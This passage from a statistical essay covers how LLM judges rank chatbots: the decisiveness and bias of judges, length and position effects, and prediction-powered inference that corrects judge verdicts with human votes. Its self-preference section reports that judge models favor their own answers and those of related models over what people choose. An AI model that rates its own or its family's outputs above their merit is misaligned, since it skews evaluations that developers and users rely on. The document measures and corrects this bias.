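where w is the human win rate, so 80% becomes 90% and 55% becomes 57%.

A decisive judge widens every gap between chatbots without changing their order, whereas a noisy one narrows the gaps. Evaluators therefore need fewer verdicts from a decisive judge to find the order. A judge may be more decisive than Arena's voters because they are many people with different tastes, or because judges recognize strong systems by surface features. Gera and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation is right.

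They define a judge's *system bias* as the average difference between its win rates for a system and the human ones:

bias(A) = average over opponents B of [judge's win rate of A over B − human win rate of A over B]

A judge's decisiveness alone would give strong systems a positive bias and weak ones a negative bias, so the human win rates are first run through the fitted curve, and only the remaining difference is counted as bias. Most judges strongly favored one open model, Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. They marked down a 2023 version of GPT-4, which came 27th in the human ranking and had a median rank of 38th among the judges. A bias that most judges share may come from the prompts, though, because the judges and the voters saw different questions. Athene-70B may simply have been better at Arena-Hard.

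A judge's overall tendency to bias was measured as the standard deviation of its biases across all systems. Tau had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with this bias measure. The two traits were almost unrelated (−0.07), and together they account for about 58% of the variation in tau between judges. That share describes these 48 judges and may not hold for others, since 40 of them are the same ten models in different formats. The average squared error in win rates was only weakly related to tau (−0.19), probably because decisive judges misstate win rates without changing the order of the systems.

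### A diagnosis in steps

An evaluator with votes and verdicts on the same answers can separate the two kinds of error as follows.

1. Calculate the system bias of every system with the formula above. Bootstrap the prompts to get a margin for each.
2. Plot the biases against the systems' average human win rates, like the score differences earlier. An upward slope again means exaggerated gaps, here from a decisive judge, and a downward slope means random error.
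3. Look at the systems that lie far from the line, which are likely to be in the wrong place.
4. Compare the answers of those systems with the rest for length, formatting and position, and check whether the judge rewards these features more than people do.
5. Mark every system that comes from the judge's developer or learned from its output, and recalculate tau without them.

Step 2 implies that a noisy judge's bias for a system with average human win rate w should be exactly −2f(w − ½).

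The 2023 table has no individual votes, but the Elo scores imply a win rate for each pair of systems. Each system's overall win rate is the average of these rates over its seven opponents.

| System | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% | 91% | +15 |
| Guanaco-65B | 54% | 55% | +1 |
| Guanaco-7B | 52% | 34% | −18 |
| Guanaco-33B | 52% | 50% | −1 |
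| Vicuna-13B | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Guanaco-13B | 46% | 39% | −7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% | 47% | +9 |
| Bard | 36% | 37% | +1 |

If GPT-4 were merely a noisy judge that reversed 30% of the raters' choices, its own win rate would have fallen by about 15 points and Guanaco-7B's by one. Instead, GPT-4's rose by 15 points and Guanaco-7B's fell by 18. GPT-4's decisiveness as a judge could explain the rise for GPT-4, the strongest system, but not the rise for ChatGPT, which the raters placed seventh. GPT-4 scored the two OpenAI systems higher than the raters did, the two smallest Guanaco models lower, and the other four almost the same.

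Chance could still account for part of these differences. If the gap between judge and raters varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 0.4, each difference has a margin of error of about 9 points on 80 prompts. The shifts for Guanaco-13B and ChatGPT would then be close to that margin, and the other two would be clearly outside it.

### Five current judges on the same votes

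Han and Kim's study is a better test than JuStRank in one respect, since its judges read the same answers as the voters. Besides the rankings, Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge favored each provider's systems than the voters did. The table shows these differences in percentage points.

| Judge | Tau | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
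| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |

The rankings alone weren't enough to detect these preferences. The researchers simulated judges that matched the real ones in tie rate and agreement with voters but made their errors at random. All five real taus fell within the range of the simulated ones, even Luna's 0.17. With only nine systems, random errors can produce a wide range of taus, so neither a low tau nor a high one shows whether a judge is biased. The provider figures are much more reliable because each is based on 870 to 2,163 comparisons.

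The two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, also have strong preferences, and nearly the same ones. The voters put the four systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's three systems in the bottom three. Haiku and Flash-Lite exaggerate that order, as decisive judges do. Opus, Sonnet and Luna rank Anthropic's systems higher than the voters do, so their rankings agree less with the voters'. Opus and Sonnet, for example, put Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters put it seventh.

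More verdicts didn't repair those rankings. For the 23 pairs of systems on which the voters were at least 10 points from an even split, the researchers drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons. They looked for the smallest sample size at which a judge favored the same system as the voters in 95% of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. When these judges agreed with people about a pair, one verdict carried more information than one vote. Sonnet didn't reach 95% at any sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8, and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was on the opposite side of 50% from the voters' or too close to 50% for 100 verdicts to be enough, as with the biased judge in the first table.

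People without human votes often check a judge by repeating the comparison with a second judge from another company. In this study, the conclusions that two low-cost judges shared matched the voters' conclusion 90% of the time on average, against 80% for a single judge. The whole gain came from Luna. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were wrong about the same one. A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but two judges that agree may share a mistake. A vote among all five judges did no better than the best single judges, with a tau of 0.78.

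The three low-cost judges also disagreed with the same voters. On 2,351 comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Noisy votes could explain this gap without any bias shared by the judges, because each comparison had only one voter. Suppose that a quarter of the votes go against what most readers would choose, and that each judge independently misses the majority's choice 15% of the time. All three judges would then contradict the vote on about 15.6% of the comparisons, even with no shared bias. Over whole pairs of systems, where this noise averages out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23. That favors the noisy-vote explanation, though it doesn't rule out some shared bias on single answers.

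The researchers acknowledge several limits. The study covers nine systems from 2025, one prompt, and only one low-cost judge per provider. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result, and the benefit of replication depends on Luna alone. The researchers had also planned a sixth judge, an open model, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. The prompt was in English, although 37% of the comparisons were in other languages.

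### Do judges favor their own answers?

GPT-4 overrated its own answers in 2023, and current judges do the same. Arena found in September 2026 that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, based on 1,460 English comparisons that twelve models judged. The 70% is a relative increase, so if people chose a system's answers in 40% of its comparisons, the system would choose them in 68%. Most judges also favored models from the same family, and the judges agreed with each other far more often than with people.

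Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what researchers have called self-preference is something else. A judge often votes for its own wrong answer because it can't tell right from wrong on that question, and it would make the same mistake about anyone's wrong answer. To separate the two, they took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that the judge chose it over a better one. They then replaced it with a wrong or inferior answer from another model and measured again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

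excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but the excess was just 0.3 points. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 had a negative excess, meaning it chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones.

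The effect remained for some judges. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers on MMLU 62% of the time, with an excess of 19 points. It is the largest of the Qwen2.5 models, and it had a bigger excess than the smaller ones on all three tests with checkable answers (general knowledge, mathematics and code). Most of the judges are models from 2023 and 2024, so the study can't show how large the excess is for current models.

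The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Arena compares a judge with the voters, while Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge's treatment of itself with its treatment of others. A judge that rewards long, carefully formatted answers and also writes that way will prefer its own answers more often than people do, and Arena's comparison will count this. But the judge will like similar answers from any other model equally well, so Roytburg and colleagues' comparison will show no excess.

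Arena's figure matters to an evaluator who wants to match human preferences, because the judge's system ranks too high whatever the cause. The excess matters for choosing a remedy. If the cause is a shared taste, leaving out the judge's own system won't be enough, because other systems with the same style gain too. In Han and Kim's data, OpenAI's Luna favored Anthropic's systems far more than Anthropic's own judges did, and Anthropic's Haiku marked Anthropic's systems down. Flash-Lite favored Google's systems by 15.5 points, but Haiku also favored them by 12.6, so loyalty can explain only a little of Flash-Lite's preference.

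Other studies find that a smaller but real self-preference remains. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested nine judges, using expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to control for quality. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable solutions to test whether strong models prefer their own answers simply because the answers are better. They reported that self-preference fell when the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, this reasoning reduced self-preference inconsistently and made some Qwen models more biased.

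Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms to hide authorship made judges less likely to favor their own answers. The preference returned when the researchers evened out the style of both answers more completely. They suspect that a judge can recognize its own work from the content as well as the wording.

A judge's preference for related models can also extend beyond its own company's systems. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favored systems trained on text written by the judge itself, by a model it descends from, or by another member of its family. Developers often train on model-written text, and an evaluator may not know which model wrote it. It is therefore worth flagging any system whose training data is undisclosed, as well as models from the judge's own family.

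Leaving both OpenAI systems out of the 2023 table lowers tau from 0.571 for all eight systems to 0.467 for the remaining six. Most of the disagreement remains because Guanaco-7B is still in the table. Self-preference therefore can't be the main reason GPT-4's order differed from the raters'.

### Length, style and position

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google, in auditing advice published in October 2026, warned that judges may favor longer answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. The size of each problem varies a great deal between judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On a scale where 0 means no preference, their preference for a particular style, usually formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Position bias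 was at most 0.04.

Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12). When Soumik truncated answers so that the longer version was better, all five models picked the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could tell padding from missing content, at least in extreme cases. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's length preference before correcting it, since a standard penalty for long answers would make Claude Sonnet 4 a worse judge.

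The simplest check is to compare the judge with people on the same answers. If voters choose the longer answer in 55% of comparisons and the judge does in 70%, the judge's extra preference for length is 15 points. Because longer answers may also be better, the evaluator can fit the Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms for length, formatting and position, as Arena does, once to the votes and once to the judge's verdicts. The judge's bias is the difference between its coefficients and the human ones. Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes most of the position bias, though the extra ties shrink the gaps between systems. In Han and Kim's study, the judges were consistent across the two orders in 78% to 89% of comparisons.

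The best-known correction for length dates from 2024. AlpacaEval had a judge compare each system's answers with those of one fixed opponent, and developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with three ingredients: the system's strength, the difference in length from the opponent's answer, and the difficulty of the prompt. In simplified form,

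log-odds that the system wins = s + c × L + g × h

where s is the system's strength, L is the length difference (squeezed to lie between −1 and 1), h is the difficulty of the prompt and g is how strongly difficulty affects this system. They then set L to zero, kept everything else, and averaged the predicted win rates over all prompts. The result estimates how often the system would have won if both answers had been equally long.

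For example, a system that wins 60% of its comparisons has a log-odds of winning of 0.41. If L is typically 0.8 and the fitted c is 0.5, length accounts for 0.40 of that. The corrected win rate is almost exactly 50%, so nearly all of the system's lead came from longer answers.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Since Arena's voters also like long answers to some extent, the gain suggests that the judge liked them more than the voters did. The same correction may not help a current judge, or one that already prefers short answers. Also, if a system's answers are longer because they cover more of the question, setting L to zero removes credit that the system earned.

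### Which side is right

These measurements don't show whether the judge or the voters have the better opinion. The system bias of −18 points for Guanaco-7B measures how GPT-4 differs from three crowdworkers, and it would be the same if the workers had missed errors that GPT-4 caught. Voters reward style as well as substance. Arena acknowledged that they don't always notice false claims when it launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account along with preference.

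Han and Kim's results raise the same doubt about current judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less than the smaller, cheaper Haiku did. The larger models may put correctness above presentation, as the researchers suggest, or they may favor a style they share with other Claude models. We can't tell which from this study, because its only standard is the vote. Haiku, with a tau of 0.89, best predicts what Arena's visitors like, but it may be the wrong judge for grading medical advice.

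To find out whether the judge or the voters are right, an evaluator needs evidence from outside both rankings. Where questions have checkable answers, such as code that passes or fails its tests, the evaluator can count how often each side chose a wrong answer over a right one. For open questions, experts can read a sample of the comparisons on which the judge and the majority of voters disagree, without knowing which side chose which answer. The sample should come mostly from the systems with the largest bias, since those disagreements change the ranking. For the 2023 table, that would mean starting with Guanaco-7B's answers.

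## Combining human votes and judge verdicts in one ranking

An evaluator who has measured a judge's bias can subtract it, which is most useful when two systems are close and votes are scarce. A few hundred votes reflect what people prefer but leave a wide margin of error. Thousands of judge verdicts give a narrower margin, but the estimate may be wrong because judges consistently favor some systems. The statistical method *prediction-powered inference* combines the two, using the verdicts for precision and the votes to remove the bias.

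### Correcting a win rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often people prefer system A to system B.

1. The judge compares A and B on 2,000 prompts that have no votes, and prefers A on 56% of them.
2. On 200 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both a person and the judge compare the answers. The judge prefers A on 57% and people prefer A on 52%.
3. The evaluator averages vote minus verdict over the 200 prompts, which gives −0.05, and adds it to 0.56. The corrected win rate is 0.51.

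On the Elo scale, the correction cuts A's lead from about 42 points to 7. The sum can also be written as 0.52 + (0.56 − 0.57). A's win rate in the human votes is 52%, but its win rate with the judge is one percentage point higher on these 200 prompts than on the other 2,000, so the estimate drops to 51%. A constant bias in the judge cancels out because it shifts both of the judge's win rates equally.

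The two sets of prompts are separate, so their sampling errors are independent and the variances add:

standard error = √(Var(verdict)/N + Var(vote − verdict)/n)

Here N is 2,000 and n is 200. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, vote minus verdict is 0 when the two match and 1 or −1 when they differ. If they differ on 15% of prompts, the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, where 0.05 is the size of the mean difference. Adding the verdicts then reduces the standard error from 0.035 for the 200 votes alone to about 0.029.

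If vote and verdict differ on 30% of prompts, the standard error rises to 0.040, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. The break-even point in this example is a disagreement rate of about 23%, which current judges can easily exceed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human vote on 32% of about 55,000 Arena comparisons.

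### Weighting the verdicts

The remedy is to give the verdicts a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (judge's win rate on the N prompts) + average of (vote − λ × verdict) on the n prompts

With λ = 1 this is the full correction above, and with λ = 0 it is the win rate from the votes alone. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, so the evaluator can choose the value that makes the standard error smallest:

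λ = Cov(vote, verdict) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(verdict))

| Vote and verdict differ on | Best λ | Corrected win rate | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best λ | The 200 votes are now worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of prompts | 0.64 | 0.514 | 0.029 | 0.026 | about 360 votes |
| 30% of prompts | 0.37 | 0.516 | 0.040 | 0.033 | about 230 votes |

Weighting makes the poorer judge slightly useful again, with its 2,000 verdicts adding as much information as about 30 more votes. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the votes would get a weight near zero. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the guarantee that weighting never hurts is only approximate when there are few votes.

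Another way to limit the damage is to use verdicts selectively. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people and uses only those verdicts. The evaluator still has to correct for the selection, since the selected comparisons aren't typical of the rest.

The correction also depends on how the evaluator chose the 200 prompts. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) warn in *AutoEval Done Right* that the guarantees fail if the prompts with votes don't represent the prompts without them. In the 2023 study by Dettmers and colleagues, for example, the human votes on the original 80 prompts can't safely correct GPT-4's verdicts on the 953 extra prompts, because GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT very differently on the two sets. Sending people only the comparisons on which the judge was unsure causes the same problem, unless the evaluator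 reweights the votes to compensate.

### From win rates to ranks

Boyeau and colleagues extend the method to Bradley–Terry scores. If L is the average negative log-probability of the observed choices, which an ordinary fit minimizes, the combined fit minimizes

L(votes) − λ × L(verdicts on the same comparisons) + λ × L(verdicts on all other comparisons)

They tested it on 16,000 Arena comparisons among 20 systems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They hid most of the votes, estimated the scores from the remaining votes and all the verdicts, and repeated this over 250 random splits. Adding the verdicts was as useful as collecting 20% to 25% more votes, and the gain ranged from 20% to 35% across several judges. This is close to the gain in the second row of the table above. The estimated rankings also correlated better with the ranking from all the votes. The researchers' Python package, *ppi_py*,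 does the calculation.

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, produce rank intervals, which they call rank-sets. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each system's average win rate against all the others, with the correction and weight described above. A tie counts as a win for neither side.
2. Estimate how the errors in these win rates vary together, and build a region that contains all the true win rates at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
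3. For each pair of systems, check whether one is ahead of the other everywhere in that region.
4. Turn these results into rank intervals by the usual count of systems ahead and behind.

With enough data, the intervals contain all the true ranks at once with at least the chosen probability, however biased the judge is. But they are conservative. With 12 systems at the 95% level, two systems count as different only if their win rates are 4.6 standard errors apart, whereas a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs would require about 3.4.

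Their experiment used 12 systems from Arena's 2023 data and three judges, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 6,336 comparisons and kept the human votes on 990 of them, or 15 per pair of systems. The baseline intervals used all 6,336 votes. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most probable rank differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 systems, including the top two. After adding the 990 votes, it differed for 3 systems. The counts were the same with the other two judges.

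The researchers also measured how often a method's intervals overlapped the baseline's for all 12 systems at once. Intervals from verdicts alone were narrow but in the wrong place, and they overlapped far less often than the others, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 votes gave a better balance of width and overlap than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not. All methods scored low on a stricter test, which required the intervals to fully contain every baseline interval, and verdicts alone scored at or near zero.

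These figures don't directly test the 95% guarantee, because nobody knows the true ranks. The baseline also includes the 990 votes that the combined method used, which makes the two more alike. But those votes are only 16% of the baseline, so the overlap can't explain a difference of orders of magnitude.

### How many votes a judge can save

More verdicts can't make up for a weak relationship between vote and verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that n votes plus any number of verdicts are worth at most

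n / (1 − ρ²)

votes, where ρ is the correlation between vote and verdict. No unbiased method can do better. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.49 if vote and verdict differ on 15% of prompts, so the 200 votes could never be worth more than about 390. If they differ on 30%, ρ² is 0.16 and the limit is about 240.

Their main result follows from this formula. When the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. The human labels are then worth at most twice their number, so bias correction saves at most half of them. For example, suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. Even if all of the judge's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, half of the answers it marks wrong are correct, and the labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If its mistakes are evenly split between correct and incorrect answers,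 the factor is only 1.25.

The proof of the factor of two assumes that:

- human labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no scores;
- the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds;
- the human labels are a uniform random sample;
- the method treats the scores as a black box and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt.

The second assumption usually fails for close chatbots. Success there means winning a comparison, which each system does about half the time, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies and gives a similar answer. For two evenly matched systems and a judge that favors neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge needs about 85% agreement with the votes to double their value, and 70% agreement adds only 19%. Few judges reach 85% on single votes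 for close pairs, because voters disagree with each other.

The experiments support this. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the best possible factor came close to two for some systems but never reached it. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no consistently raised the factor, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

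Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialized evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

### Choosing which pairs people see

The formulas so far assume that the comparisons people vote on are chosen at random. Arena and similar sites instead choose pairs partly based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method fails when pairs are chosen this way. A single score per system never describes preferences perfectly, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs come up most often.

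Their solution is to weight each vote by one over the probability that the site would choose that pair, so a comparison with a 2% chance of selection counts five times as much as one with a 10% chance. They tested it on 10 systems, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 more prompts that had only judge verdicts. The site showed a pair from the top five systems in 90% of rounds and a random pair in the rest. Intervals meant to contain the true gap between two systems 90% of the time did so 88% of the time for the worst-covered pair. With the standard correction, the intervals for the worst-covered pair contained the true gap none of the time.

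Choosing pairs deliberately can help when the goal is only to identify the best system. LMSYS found that it hardly improved the precision of all the scores together. But when Sargent and colleagues tried to find only the best system, votes on random pairs were enough to identify it in 38% of trials. This rose to 52% when most votes went to pairs that included a system still in contention for first place, and to 74% when judge verdicts were also added.

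The gain from the verdicts may be smaller in practice. In this experiment, a reward model cast the votes, and the judge was an average of ten models. A reward model's preferences are probably more regular than those of thousands of people, and so easier for a judge to predict.

The researchers also proved that people have to keep voting on every pair of chatbots. If the chance that people are asked to vote on a pair falls towards zero, no number of verdicts from an imperfect judge restores the usual precision for that pair's win rate. A site with a good judge can collect these votes less often.

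### Systems without any votes

A newly released system has verdicts but no votes, so the evaluator has nothing to correct it with directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, learn the correction from older systems that have both. Their model of a judge is

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = c × (θᵢ − θⱼ) + h

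where θᵢ and θⱼ are the human scores, c is how strongly the judge reacts to a gap between them, and h is its bias for features of the two answers, such as length or formatting. Once past data have fixed c and h, the new system's verdicts give an estimate of its human score.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 20 Arena systems, treating each in turn as new and hiding its votes. On average, the method placed a system 0.55 places from its human rank, compared with 0.85 for an adapted version of Chatzi and colleagues' method. The typical error in the score was about 32 Elo points, compared with 50 when they pooled votes and verdicts. An error of 32 points is small enough for choosing a shortlist but too large for ranking systems with close scores.

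More verdicts reduce this error only up to a point, because the votes on the older systems set the human scale. The method also assumes that, after accounting for the measured features, a judge treats the new system as it treated the old ones. A new system trained on the judge's output could break that assumption.

Arena uses the same general idea for its AutoEval scores, which went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The model that votes in place of people is a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. To score a new system, Arena goes through four steps:

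1. It samples real prompts and answers from its live comparisons.
2. It has the new system answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference becomes a fractional vote. With a standard softmax, a difference of 1 gives about 73% of the vote to the better answer.
4. Arena fits its usual ranking to these votes for the new system and human votes for all the others.

The last step puts the new score on the human scale, because the opponents' scores come from human votes. The score appears on the same leaderboard, labeled "AutoEval", and Arena updates it once it has enough human votes. Prediction-powered inference subtracts a measured bias for the new system, but the process as Arena describes it does not. Arena relies on the training votes to make the reward model's preferences resemble people's, and on later votes to correct its errors.

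To test the scores, Arena trained a reward model on votes through April 2026 and scored the systems released afterwards. The rank correlation between the AutoEval and human rankings was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores were well within the confidence intervals of the human scores. In pairwise comparisons among more than 40 systems, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and always when it was more than 15.

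These are strong results, and testing on later systems is the right design. But a correlation of 0.98 over a varied field can hide errors among closely ranked systems. The two accuracy figures also imply that all the errors on gaps above 10 points were on gaps of 10 to 15, so accuracy in that range must have been lower than the overall figure. Arena gives no accuracy for gaps of 5 to 10 points, and treats systems within 5 points as indistinguishable even with human votes.

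### A decision guide

Judge verdicts alone are enough to rank one system above another when the lead they show is larger than any bias the judge is likely to have. If the judge's largest measured bias against human votes on similar systems was 10 percentage points, a win rate of 62% over 2,000 verdicts (a lead of about 85 Elo points) is enough, since the sampling margin is about 2 points. Verdicts are therefore good for dropping weak systems and drawing up a shortlist. A system with an unusual style, or one related to the judge, first needs its own check against human votes. With 200 votes, the margin of error on the judge's bias for that system is about 5 points if votes and verdicts differ on 15% of prompts, and about 8 points if they differ on 30%.

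For closer systems, the evaluator should collect votes, mainly on the pairs that could change the decision. If the aim is to pick one system, these are the pairs that include a system whose rank interval still contains first place. The evaluator should choose the prompts within each pair at random. About a tenth of the votes should go to random pairs, and the evaluator should record the selection probabilities for use in the fit. The table shows roughly how many decisive votes a direct comparison needs, assuming an evenly matched pair, an unbiased judge and unlimited verdicts.

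| Gap to detect | Votes alone | With a judge that agrees on 70% | With a judge that agrees on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Elo points | 380 | 320 | 190 |
| 20 Elo points | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 Elo points | 9,500 | 8,000 | 4,800 |

If the evaluator cannot reach these numbers, they should report a tie and state whether the data show that the systems are equivalent or leave their order uncertain. In the worked example with 15% disagreement, the corrected win rate of 0.514 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.57, or a lead of −26 to +45 Elo points. If only gaps above 20 points matter, this interval leaves the order uncertain, and the two systems should share a rank with the interval printed beside it.
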